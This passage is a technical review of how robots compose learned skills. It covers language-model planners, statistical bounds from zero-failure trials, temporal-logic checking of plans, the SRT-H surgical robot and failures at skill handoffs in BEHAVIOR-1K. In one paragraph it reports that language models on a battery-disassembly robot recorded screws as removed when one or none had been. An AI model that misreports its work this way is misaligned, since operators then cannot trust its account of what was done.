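The main test was a simulated task in which a robot presses a button to open a barrier, then pushes two blocks through and aligns them with their targets. PACTS had higher rewards and more accurate predicates than a policy with a separate predicate classifier in each of four combinations of training method and network design. In the best combination, PACTS reached the maximum reward of 1.00 in all seven runs, while the separate system averaged 0.83. Predicate accuracy was 94% for PACTS and 79% for the separate classifier.

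The advantage was less consistent in two more realistic tasks, working in a kitchen and preparing coffee. PACTS earned a higher reward in only one of the four combinations and predicted predicates more accurately in two. Generating beliefs can therefore make the movements worse, although the extra information may still help a planner enough to outweigh this.

To test whether skills could be combined, the researchers trained them separately and gave a planner goals that the demonstrations had not covered. In one run, the researchers closed the barrier after the robot had opened it and begun to align a block. The beliefs reflected the change, and the planner had the robot reopen the barrier before finishing the alignment. The real-robot demonstrations always showed four coloured cubes being packed, but the planner could request only the red and yellow ones. The tests show that recovery is possible,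 but without success rates they don't show how often it works.

PACTS still requires people to define the predicates and operators by hand and label the demonstrations. SymSkill, from the University of Pennsylvania, removes more of this work by learning predicates, operators and skills together from unlabelled, unsegmented demonstrations. It learns the boundaries between skills from the same data as the predicates, so a skill can end where a predicate changes. SkillWrapper addresses the case where a team already has a library of black-box skills and cannot choose where they end in this way.

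### When the image gives the wrong answer

A plan can be correct and still fail if the robot misjudges the current state. On the Franka arm, GPT-5 judged predicates correctly 87% of the time overall, but all its errors were in two of the six predicates, "the gripper is empty" and "the robot is holding the object", which nearly every operator uses. It judged those two correctly only 60% of the time, and the researchers attribute all the planning failures to them. The errors occurred because a sponge was hard to distinguish from the background.

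Even much higher accuracy leaves many errors when a planner needs several answers at once. The two-armed robot's twelve predicates averaged 98.5% accuracy. If the errors were independent, at least one predicate would be wrong in about one image in six. Errors also tend to occur when the answer matters most, because a hand closing around an object hides it from the camera.

Wrong labels can also damage the learned operators. A precondition has to appear in every successful run of a group, so one wrong label can remove it or create a second operator without it. If each label is correct 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 successful runs is 64%. A later failure may reveal the problem, but SkillWrapper would then look for a new predicate even though the existing one was adequate.

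A better camera position can help when the sponge blends into the background, but asking the same model about the same image again would not help much. In a separate test of two viewpoints, accuracy on the two gripper predicates was 100% from the closer one and 80% from the other. With PACTS, the coordinator could also take another look when a belief is near 0.5, although a policy's belief can be wrong even when it is close to 0 or 1. For some predicates, a camera is the wrong sensor. The position of the gripper's fingers and the force on them would often show whether the robot is holding a sponge, whatever its colour.

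## A language model that arranges tested robot motions

A language model can choose skills without the lists of preconditions and effects that SkillWrapper learns for a planner, because it can often infer a sensible order from the skills' names. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system of this kind for a kitchen robot at Google. At each step, a language model scores how well each skill's description fits as the next step of the instruction, and a learned value function estimates the skill's chance of success from the current state. SayCan runs the skill with the highest product of the two numbers and repeats until "done" scores highest. After a spill, "pick up the sponge" may fit the instruction best, but its estimated chance of success is low while no sponge is in view, so the robot looks for one first. On 101 instructions, SayCan chose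 a correct sequence for 84% and completed 74% in a mock kitchen, compared with 81% and 60% in a real one. On 21 tasks with drawers, it planned every sequence correctly but completed only 33%. Its only feedback was the estimate for the next skill, so it could fail to detect that the previous one had gone wrong.

These percentages are averages over the instructions that Ahn and colleagues tried, but a factory needs a figure for the particular behaviour it is about to run.

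### A graph of supplied motions

In *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023) present a method they developed at Siemens for obtaining such a figure. Their system turns a plain-language request into a robot behaviour, and they demonstrated it by having a robot scoop granular material.

Engineers supply a set of motions, and the language model may only arrange them in a directed graph, where each arrow leads from one motion to another that can follow it. The model doesn't write motor commands. A scooping graph might lead from sensing to scooping to tipping, with an arrow back to sensing if the container needs more material.

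Each motion has a certificate, a yes-or-no check of whether a run did what the motion is meant to do. The certificate works like a postcondition that a program can evaluate, so a computer can also score runs of the whole graph.

Benton and colleagues then test the whole composed behaviour. For each trial, they draw the conditions at random, run the graph from start to finish and record whether it succeeded. This also works for graphs in which chance decides which arrow the robot follows, because each trial includes that choice. Each trial also includes the handoffs, so the test doesn't need the separate success rates or matching entry and exit sets which the labyrinth calculation requires.

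### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the behaviour succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is below 0.95, the probability of 100 successes is less than

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

A behaviour with a success rate below 95% would therefore pass all 100 trials less than 0.6% of the time. If a behaviour does pass them all, the team can be 99.4% confident that its success rate is at least 95%. The 99.4% measures how reliably the test rejects inadequate behaviours, not how often the robot succeeds.

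Confidence of 1 − δ that the success rate is at least *q* requires *q*ⁿ ≤ δ, so *n* ≥ ln δ / ln *q*.

| Success rate to establish | Trials without failure for 95% confidence | Trials without failure for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Benton and colleagues ran their 100 trials in simulation, on a task where an agent moves through a grid. Another 2,000 simulated runs also succeeded. Together, the 2,100 runs support a success rate of at least 99.8% in the simulator, with 95% confidence.

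The researchers ran 59 scooping trials on the real robot, the smallest number that can give 95% confidence in a success rate of 95%. The trials are good evidence about this scooping behaviour, but they tested little of the language model's ability to arrange motions, because the behaviour used a single scooping motion and a person chose the pose from which the robot sensed the material.

A team that decides in advance to allow one failure needs 93 trials for the same guarantee. Starting a new count of 59 after each failure would give poor behaviours extra chances to pass, as in the labyrinth. Even a behaviour that succeeds 99% of the time has a 45% chance of failing the 59-trial test, which allows no failures.

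The bound also assumes that the certificates detect every failure. If they detect only a fraction *d*, 59 trials without a recorded failure limit the true failure rate to 5%/*d*. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, describes a VLM judge that accepted 61 of 101 failed runs as successes. With that judge, the limit would be almost 13%.

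### When the work differs from the tests

The guarantee applies to conditions drawn in the same way as those in the tests. Suppose a team tests only dry sand, but 20% of the sand in use is damp. The trials give no information about damp sand, so the guaranteed success rate falls from 95% to 76% (0.8 × 0.95). The drop is smaller if every condition in use also occurred in the tests and none is more than twice as common in use as in the tests. The limit on the failure rate then at most doubles, from 5% to 10%.

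Engineers rarely know such a factor for the move from a simulator to a real robot, which can change friction, sensing and timing at once. Li and colleagues report that one set of programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes, but in 62 of 80 on the real robot. In robotic endoscopy, a combination of controllers that had looked promising on recorded data completed none of 16 physical insertions. The 2,100 simulated runs of the grid task could not have replaced trials on hardware.

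If the language model writes a new graph for each request, each graph needs its own trials, because the handoffs may differ even if the motions are the same. If a run takes a minute, testing each new graph 59 times delays the work by about an hour.

The team could instead draw a new request at random for each trial, have the model write a graph for it and run that graph once. This gives a bound on the average success rate over all requests, but not on the rate for any particular request. If 3% of requests lead to graphs that always fail and the rest always succeed, the system still has a 17% chance of passing 59 trials. The guarantee would be correct, since the average success rate is 97%, but it would not help a customer whose request fails every time.

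A factory that repeats the same few jobs can keep a library of tested graphs, but it has to allow for graphs that pass by chance. Among 100 graphs with success rates just below 95%, about five would pass all 59 trials. To be 95% confident that all 100 graphs succeed at least 95% of the time, the factory needs 149 trials of each without a failure.

### Checking a plan against a rule

A computer can also look for mistakes in a plan before the robot moves. It needs a precise requirement, which engineers often write in temporal logic. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, used this rule for a wheeled outdoor robot:

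G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if, then", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". "Publish velocity" is the command that drives the robot. So whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it must not send a driving command at the next step. Quartey points out that these steps are positions in a sequence, not lengths of time, so the rule does not limit how many seconds the robot may take to stop.

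The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote plans as short programs that could call functions for driving, stopping and detecting a pedestrian. Software translated each program into a finite-state automaton, a graph of the situations the program can reach and the steps between them. It combined this graph with a model of the surroundings in which any observation can follow any other. A model checker then returned either a proof that the plan follows the rule or a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks it.

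One plan for a right turn at a junction had the vehicle stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without checking again. The model checker found that a second pedestrian could appear after the stop. Test drives would reveal this problem only if a second person arrived at that moment. Another plan for the same turn had the vehicle check again before driving, and the model checker proved that this plan satisfied the rule.

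The researchers also trained the language model on 100 plans that had passed. The training took less than five minutes and raised the share of new driving plans that satisfied the rules to nearly 100%. Giving the original model one good example in its prompt worked about as well.

### Joining plans that have passed

Yang, Ward and colleagues also give a theorem for running several verified plans in sequence. Each plan must satisfy the rule, and the step from one plan to the next must not break it. Suppose the first plan ends just as a pedestrian comes into view, and the second begins with a driving command. The robot then drives towards the pedestrian, although neither plan breaks the rule by itself. Starting every plan with a new check for pedestrians would prevent this.

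These conditions are enough for the pedestrian rule, which only relates each step to the next, but not for every safety rule, although the theorem is stated for all of them. Suppose a hospital robot may give a patient at most one dose, and each of two plans gives one dose partway through. Each plan satisfies the rule on its own, and nothing happens at the handoff, but together they give two doses. To prevent this, the second plan has to start with a record of what the first has done.

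### Revising a skill's written rules

If a plan fails the check, the simplest response is to discard it and ask for another, but the next plan may contain the same mistake. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, published in June 2026, instead revise the instructions from which the language model writes its plans. VASO calls these instructions a skill, although they form a written document, not a trained policy. The document contains:

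- global safety rules, which stay fixed
- a local rule for what the skill should achieve
- labelling functions, which translate the robot's readings and commands into terms that the rules use, such as "person observed" or a speed
- a template for writing plans

One language model, GPT-5-nano, writes the document. A model checker first tests whether the document's local rule is compatible with the global rules. About 89% of the first drafts passed, and 97% passed after one revision. This test is weak because it only requires that some possible sequence of events satisfies all the rules. For example, "stop after seeing a person" and "drive forward after seeing a person" count as compatible because both are satisfied if nobody ever appears.

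GPT-4o-mini then uses the document to write a plan, and the model checker tests the plan against all the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, VASO turns the checker's counterexample into a short comment that names the rule. GPT-5-nano revises the document, and the cycle repeats without changing the weights of either language model.

The researchers tested VASO on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and on a quadcopter drone with PX4 flight software. The Jackal's skills included driving, finding objects and going around obstacles, while the drone flew in a square. Five rules applied to the Jackal and six to the drone. One early drone plan climbed at one metre per second for ten seconds, reaching 10 metres when the rule required it to stay below that height. A single revision halved the climbing speed. An early Jackal plan stopped when it saw a person and never moved again, which was safe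 but broke a local rule against staying still indefinitely.

Across 400 plans, VASO reached 97.2% compliance with the rules, or 96.6% in one of the paper's comparisons. RLVF, which retrains the language model using the results of checks, reached 93.5% and took about four times as long to train. LAD-VF, which revises an ordinary prompt with no separate rules or labelling functions, levelled off near 85%. VASO needed fewer than 100 training samples and less than 20 minutes per skill. The researchers also tested four skills on new requests of the same kind as those used in training. Compliance ranged from 92% to 100%, and the plans completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

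The compliance score is the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, not the share of plans that satisfy every rule. If five rules apply to each plan, a score of 97.2% could mean that 2.8% to 14% of plans break at least one rule. The model checker identifies these plans in advance, so the robot can refuse them. Unsafe plans that pass the check are more dangerous, and the score does not measure how many there are.

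### Wrong rules and wrong labels

A plan can pass a check because the rule is wrong. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that leading language models write well-formed temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to capture the intended requirement. Published rules can also contain mistakes. As printed, one of the three driving rules that Yang, Ward and colleagues used for training forbids the robot to stop at the next step when it sees a stop sign but no pedestrian or car.

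The labelling functions are another source of error, since in VASO a language model writes them and nothing verifies them. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which the drone must not fly faster than one metre per second, but the function for speed ignores vertical motion. A command to fly at 0.8 metres per second north, 0.6 east and 0.5 upwards then counts as 1.0 and the plan passes, although the true speed is √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Replacing handwritten functions with generated ones lowered the final compliance score by less than one percentage point, so such errors had little effect on the average, but a single one can invalidate the proof for a particular plan.

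Even a correctly calculated label may describe a command instead of its result. The Jackal's speed function returns the speed in the program's last command, so the label does not change if the robot rolls faster than that on a slope.

### A closed gripper in the model

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup over a laptop, and its plan must satisfy this rule:

G(¬gripper closed → X ¬lift)

Under one rule, the robot may lift only if the gripper was closed at the previous step. The plan closes the gripper, lifts the cup and carries it across. The labelling function makes "gripper closed" true as soon as the program sends the closing command. In every sequence in the model, the closing command comes before the lift, so the model checker proves that the plan satisfies the rule.

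On the real robot, low air pressure leaves the gripper's fingers slightly open. The label is still true, so the arm lifts the cup, and it slips out above the laptop. The model checker worked correctly, but its model did not include the case where the program sends the command and the gripper fails to close.

A sensor that measures the position of the fingers would correct this label, but the plan could still fail because the fingers might close completely beside the cup. The label "gripper closed" would then be correct even though the gripper was empty. The rule should instead require that the robot is holding the cup, and a measurement should support that label, for example by showing that the fingers have stopped at the cup's width.

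The model must also allow the grasp to fail. After the closing command, "the robot holds the cup" could become either true or false, just as a pedestrian could appear or not appear at any step. The model checker would then reject any plan in which the robot lifts without first checking the grasp. The proof would still assume that the sensor is correct, but not that every grasp succeeds.

In *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly*, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a robot that removes screws from electric-car batteries. The models were asked to remove the last five screws and update an inventory. In one version, they had to find the right commands among 39 general services. They failed in 13 of 30 trials, and in 11 of those the inventory listed all five screws as removed when the robot had removed one or none. A rule that allowed a model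 to report completion only when the inventory listed every screw as removed would have been satisfied in all 11 of those trials.

In the other version, the models called a ready-made removal tool that updated the inventory only after confirming the physical removal. All 30 trials succeeded. With this tool, the models also didn't have to search through 39 services, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the confirmation.

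## A surgical robot whose upper level corrects its lower level: SRT-H

The screw-removal tool checked its result after it finished. A coordinator can also watch a skill while it runs and correct a mistake before it does damage, which matters in surgery because nobody can undo a cut. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot that works this way. The robot performed the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body and succeeded every time.

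### Seventeen steps and two networks

Before taking out a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip shut and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) documents the robot's training data and divides this phase into 17 steps. One arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to expose the two tubes. The other arm places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right. It returns to a home position after every clip and every cut, so nine steps act on tissue and eight are returns.

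SRT-H has two neural networks, both trained on human demonstrations. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the upper network, the coordinator, processes the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds. It then produces a task instruction (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction (such as "move the right gripper away from me"), and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is needed.

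The flag determines which of the two instructions the lower network receives. During a correction, it gets no task instruction and has to infer the task from the images. It also uses a camera on each instrument. The network generates about two seconds of movement, carries out the first 20 to 30 time steps and then repeats the process with new images. Carrying out those steps takes a second or less at 30 steps per second, the rate of the training recordings, so the network can adjust to moving tissue several times between two decisions by the coordinator. The same network performs all 17 steps and all the corrections, so a skill in this system is that network given a particular instruction.

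The order of the steps never changes, so a fixed script could supply it. The coordinator's harder task is determining when to move to the next step. It has no separate output for success, so a step ends when the coordinator predicts the next task instruction. Its five input images hold little history, so it probably has to estimate progress from what is visible, such as the number of clips already on a tube. The design does not enforce a rule like "never cut a tube before it has three clips", although a simple counter could.

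In tests, the coordinator chose the right task instruction 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time. It chose the right correction from 18 possible movements 70% of the time. A five-minute operation contains 100 decisions, so at these rates the coordinator would choose about three wrong task instructions and five wrong flags. Many of these errors may be harmless, for example if the instruction changes a moment too early. The coordinator can also replace a poor correction three seconds later, but if the new images look much like the old ones, it may well repeat the mistake.

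*SutureBot* (2025), a later project on stitching with some of the same researchers, tested a similar coordinator by replacing it with a person. The coordinator had detected every change of task in recorded data and named the right task 89% of the time. Success rates were about the same when a person gave the instructions, so most of the remaining failures in that system seem to come from the movements rather than the instructions.

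### Recording mistakes on purpose

To teach SRT-H to recover from errors, the data collectors put the instruments in bad positions, as if the robot had missed a grasp or misaligned a gripper, and then recorded themselves recovering and finishing the step. During training, the correction flag was true for these recordings and false for the ordinary ones. Hansen and colleagues count about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, roughly 20 hours in total. The dataset paper says the demonstrators were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although press reports describe them as surgeons.

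All these demonstrations came from 34 organs, about 540 per organ. To repeat a step on the same tissue, the assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only on the last repetition. The robot therefore had many examples of each movement but far fewer of different anatomy. *SimRetract* (2026) trains a robot to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds tissue aside during open surgery, and its results suggest that limited variety can lower performance. A model trained on 500 ordinary episodes from 500 grasp positions succeeded in 78% of grasps, compared with 58% for training on 750 episodes, including recoveries, from 250 positions.

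Staged mistakes are also limited to those that people thought of. Kim and colleagues addressed this for the coordinator with a version of DAgger, a standard method in which the trained system runs, a person supplies the right answer where it goes wrong, and the new examples are added to the training data. Here the answers were instructions in words. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken correction the robot learned from.

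### The tests and the value of corrections

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of the eight organs, none of which had appeared in training. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself six times per operation on average. The robot also completed the work when the researchers changed the starting position and added a blood-like dye.

"Without human intervention" means that nobody corrected the robot. A person still had to load a clip or change the instrument at seven of the eight returns, and the robot paused each time. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. That comparison used modified instruments that neither clipped nor cut, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue.

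Some of the six corrections per operation may have been unnecessary, because the lower network might have recovered without help or the correction might have been a false alarm. To separate these possibilities, the researchers tested four reduced versions of the system: one without corrective instructions, one without the instrument cameras, one without the DAgger training, and one with a single network in place of both levels. They compared success, duration and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-level design made recovery more reliable.

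In a similar comparison in *SimRetract*, adding recovery demonstrations to the training raised the share of successful grasps from 78% to 90%, and the share of attempts in which the robot then kept the tissue held back from 34% to 78%. Fewer than half of the successful grasps led to a successful hold without the recovery data, but 87% did with it. A test that checked only whether the robot had grasped the retractor would have missed most of the benefit, because many of the grasps made without the recovery data were poor starting points for holding the tissue back.

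### Mistakes that finish before the next decision

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows three corrections. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and the coordinator redirects it to a single tube. In another, the applier overshoots its target, and in the third, the grasping tool misses the gallbladder. The robot could still reverse all three errors, but if the applier had closed on both tubes, an instruction to move it would have come too late.

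The coordinator decides only every three seconds, and an average training demonstration of a whole step lasts about four, so the robot could make a mistake just after one decision and complete it before the next. The decision to interrupt a skill also depends on a learned guess about the images, whereas the interruption theorem requires exact values. One remedy would be to have the coordinator decide again immediately before any clip or cut, and to let the instrument close only if the coordinator issued no correction.

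*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) replaces the fixed interval at the lower level. The method adds small disturbances while a VLA generates a movement and measures how far the resulting movements diverge. If they diverge early, the robot carries out only the first part before generating a new movement. Compared with the same VLA alone, this raised complete successes from 55% to 60% in one set of surgical tasks and from 55% to 80% in another. However, the method detects unstable movements, so it can miss a policy that moves steadily towards the wrong tube.

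### What eight successes establish

By the zero-failure bound used for the scooping robot, eight successes in eight trials give 95% confidence in a success rate of at least

0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

The results are therefore compatible with a robot that fails on three gallbladders in ten. Counting steps instead of operations does not raise the lower bound on its success rate. The robot completed 136 steps, which gives a lower bound of 97.8% per step if all steps are equally reliable and independent. An operation takes 17 steps, so the bound for a whole operation is 0.978^17, again about 0.69. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1% failure rate would mean more than 7,500 failures a year. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 operations without a failure.

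The bound also applies only to organs like those in the test. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of organs from the training data because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If the eight test organs were selected the same way, and the robot would fail on every abnormal organ, the bound for all organs falls to about 62%.

A simulator could supply many more trials. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests surgical policies in a learned model that generates what the cameras would show. For three of SRT-H's gallbladder tasks, success rates in the simulator and on the real robot were almost identical, but the comparison covered only nine trials. Even perfect agreement in nine trials would establish only that the agreement rate is at least 72%. Johns Hopkins researchers are also simulating whole operating rooms to test how robots handle unfamiliar situations (*Johns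 Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms*, Health Data Management, 2026).

### What a supervising surgeon can see

When a single network turns images directly into movements, a surgeon can monitor only the movements. SRT-H also outputs the name of the current step and any correction, and the surgeon can override it by voice or touchscreen. If the instruction is to cut the right tube while the left one is still intact, the surgeon can notice the error before the scissors reach the tube. A team can also use the named steps to identify which part of the operation goes wrong and collect more demonstrations of it.

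However, the words describe what the coordinator has requested, and the lower network may do something else. When the clip applier reached for both tubes, the task instruction could have been correct. "Left tube" also refers only to a position in the image, and Hansen and colleagues write only that it is "typically the cystic duct". If someone had exposed the wrong duct during preparation, the instruction to cut it would be the same. In these experiments, people prepared the tubes by separating them from the surrounding tissue until both were clearly visible.

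*The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, recommends that every automated function have a stated operating domain, required conditions, uncertainty, handover plan, failure modes and override rights. This list is close to a skill contract. SRT-H's steps have names and a means of override, but no stated conditions for starting. Kim and colleagues are considering uncertainty estimates, which could alert the surgeon when the robot is likely to be wrong. The alert would need to come early for the surgeon to react to a four-second step.

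### From removed organs to living patients

Some kinds of harm are harder to see in an organ outside the body. It has no blood pressure, so a small tear in the artery would not bleed, and dye changes the colour of the tissue but does not flow over it as blood would. During data collection, a clamp on the duct also kept bile from leaking out. The assistants relaxed their pull on the gallbladder between clips to avoid damaging it, which suggests that a step can easily injure tissue even when the clip ends up in the right place.

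A third robot arm and a rack held these organs still, whereas in a patient, breathing would also move the tissue. The instrument cameras are too big for the small openings used in keyhole surgery, so the version without them is closer to what a hospital could use. The publications Kim (2026) listed in August 2026 include the dataset, the simulator and the stitching study, but no trial of SRT-H on a live animal.

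Some automated surgery on people already exists. *Unleashing the Potential*, from late 2025, reports the first automatic robotic repairs of the aorta in patients, in which the robot followed a human-defined plan. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, because the machine carries out a programmed sequence under supervision. However, most surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023 had low levels of autonomy, according to *The robotic PIANO*. ZME Science also places SRT-H at level 4, but SRT-H chooses its movements based on live images, unlike the eye laser, which makes its behaviour much harder to check in advance.

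*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a different learned policy, which was used to remove the appendix from live rabbits with an instrument that cuts by electric current. The policy controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds per animal and completed the task in three of four. In the fourth, the left arm was in an awkward configuration when the policy was due to take over, and a separate safety program that monitors the joint limits stopped the arm before any command from the policy reached tissue.

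## Household tasks that fail between skills: the BEHAVIOR-1K study

The surgical robot performs its 17 steps in a fixed order, so each step always follows the same one. A household robot has to combine its skills in many orders, and a skill that works after one skill may fail after another. Rui, Zuo and colleagues measured this effect in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (July 2026). They tested the same learned skills separately and then in sequence on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday household activities in a simulator. Most of the skills succeeded more than 80% of the time on their own, but in sequence the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in a task.

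### How the coordinator runs a skill

The robot has nine skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up, placing it on a surface and opening a door. Each is a version of the VLA π0.5 trained further on that skill or a group of similar skills. To start one, the coordinator sends a call with six parts: the skill's name, the objects involved, an instruction in words, a maximum number of simulator steps, the interval between checks, and a postcondition. The call has no separate precondition or probability of success.

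The VLA then controls the robot for 200 simulator steps, a little under seven seconds. A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives images from the robot's head and both wrists and checks whether the postcondition holds. If it outputs yes with a confidence above 0.6, the coordinator advances to the next skill. Otherwise the skill continues until it reaches its limit, usually 800 steps, or the coordinator changes the plan. After a failure, the coordinator can retry the skill or replan, and it usually moves the robot back to the object first. The whole run may last twice as long as a human demonstration of the task.

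The coordinator has to decide when a skill stops because the VLA gives no reliable signal that it has finished. After a successful grasp, the VLA keeps producing movements. A single fixed running time would not work for every skill, since pressing a button took about 10 seconds in the human demonstrations and opening a door about 31. The judge and the step limit therefore serve as the option's stopping rule, but the judge checks the skill only once every 200 steps. A skill that succeeds after 210 steps runs for another six seconds before the coordinator can stop it, and in that time the robot may undo what it has just done.

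In *EmbodiedSkills*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks matter. Their system also uses π0.5 and checks progress after every short burst of movement. It succeeded in 86.2% of runs on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Success fell to 48.2% when the researchers removed the checks but kept the same skills and total running time. Without checks, the system gave each step a fixed number of bursts, which was too few in some runs and too many in others. Success at stacking three blocks fell from 92% to zero, while pressing the button on an alarm clock worked just as well.

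### Separate tests and whole tasks

To test each skill separately, Rui and colleagues restored the simulator to a moment in a human demonstration just before the skill began, then ran the learned skill from there. The VLM judged the result, and people reviewed its decisions. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 tests (86.5%): navigation in 27 of 35, grasping in 28 of 29, placing an object in a container in 11 of 13, placing one on a surface in 6 of 6, opening a door in 7 of 7, closing one in 4 of 6 and turning on a switch in 7 of 8.

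The researchers then ran ten complete tasks three times each, in the same scenes and with the same policies. For each run, one person watched the video and counted how many steps of a reference plan the robot completed.

The product rule from the labyrinth gives a rough prediction for these runs. If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.865 and the first failure ends the run, a robot completes all four steps of the radio task with probability *p*⁴, or about 56%. The average share of steps completed in a task with *n* steps is

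(*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ) / *n*

| Task | Steps in the reference plan | Predicted progress | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio | 4 | 71% | 50% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 8 | 55% | 46% |
| Move boxes to storage | 10 | 49% | 30% |
| Pick up trash | 12 | 44% | 22% |
| Set mousetraps | 12 | 44% | 8% |
| Hide Easter eggs | 12 | 44% | 0% |
| Freeze pies | 26 | 24% | 6% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 12.4 | 45% | 19.5% |

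With three runs per task, the shortfalls for the radio and the popcorn could be due to chance. Results on the longer tasks fall much further below the prediction. Navigation is less reliable than most of the other skills, but heavy use of it would explain only part of this gap. Even if half of all steps were navigation, the predicted average would be about 40%, twice the measured figure. The formula also assumes no retries, whereas the real coordinator could try again.

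Counting completed tasks would have been a poor way to detect the problem. By the same calculation, the robot should finish about two of the ten tasks in one round. In the round that Rui and colleagues analysed in detail, it finished one, the radio task.

Some of the gap may come from the measurements. The separate tests relied on a VLM with human review, while the progress scores came from a single person who gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference. The samples are also small. The skill of placing an object on a surface succeeded in all six of its tests, which shows with 95% confidence only that it succeeds at least 61% of the time.

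### Causes of failure

In the round with detailed records, the robot made 232 attempts at a skill and 132 of them failed. Rui and colleagues sorted 130 of these failures into three groups, based on the judge's stated reasons:

- In 58 attempts, the robot reached the object but could not do what was needed. Usually the grasp did not close or hold. In other cases a handle or switch did not move, or the robot put an object in the wrong position.
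- In 37, the target was out of view or the robot had chosen the wrong object. Opening a door, for example, can leave the robot facing away from whatever it needs next.
- In 35, the robot stopped too far from the object to reach it.

The researchers attribute all three groups to the states that earlier skills left behind, because the same policies had worked from saved states. There is some reason to doubt this for the first group. In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided demonstrations of 50 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks into 235,492 short skill segments and tested VLAs from saved states at the start of such segments. The simulator, not a VLM judge, checked the results. Failures were still concentrated in skills that require careful contact with objects, so some of the 58 failures may have happened from a good starting state too.

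A more controlled experiment separates the effect of the handoff from the quality of the skills. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) tested π0.5 on 64 ordered pairs of tabletop skills that handle different objects, with ten handoffs for each pair. Success fell from 98.0% to 14.2% when one skill started directly from the state the other had left. Returning just the arm to its usual starting pose raised success to 82.8%, so most of the loss came from where the first skill had left the arm. The remaining failures came mainly from collisions with objects that the first skill had moved. For example, a plate pushed across the table can block the arm as it puts cheese in a bowl.

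Resetting the arm does not always help this much. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* describes ten three-skill chains as catastrophic, although the simulator returned the arm to its home pose at every handoff. Those policies were smaller and each had learned a single task, so they may have been more sensitive to changes in the camera image. Restoring the whole scene would not work either, because changing the scene is often the purpose of the first skill. If the robot has opened a drawer to put something in it, closing the drawer makes the next skill impossible.

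A skill's success rate may be a poor guide to the state it leaves. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) cites a comparison of nine grasping policies that all completed the first part of a task about 95% of the time, but whose success rates on the next part ranged from 0% to 78%. Li and colleagues give the example of a grasp that leaves a moka pot tilted in the gripper. The robot is holding the pot, so the postcondition is true, but the placing skill may never have started with a tilted pot.

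### The arm-reach test and the judge's errors

At first, the navigation skill counted as successful when the robot reached the area around its target. Rui and colleagues compared this with a stricter postcondition, which required the target to appear close up and within arm's reach. They kept the tasks, scenes and policies the same and ran each task once with each postcondition.

| Result over ten runs | Reached the area | Within arm's reach |
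|---|---|---|
| Attempts to move to an object | 74 | 99 |
| Failures because the robot was not ready for the next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find or identify the target | 31 | 37 |
| Failures to grasp, operate or place an object | 61 | 58 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 1 |

The completed task was turning on a radio. After the robot's first move, the judge detected no radio close to the camera and answered no, so the coordinator had the robot approach again, and it later succeeded. One extra success in ten runs could easily be luck, and a stricter test will record more failures. The fourth row is more informative because it shows that failures to grasp, operate or place objects hardly changed, so better positioning alone did not solve the most common problem.

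The counts depend on the judge, so two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions without knowing its answers. They confirmed 20 of the 21 failures on which they could agree. With 95% confidence, at least 79% of the judge's failure decisions are correct. They did not check the reasons the judge gave, which are the basis for the three groups of causes.

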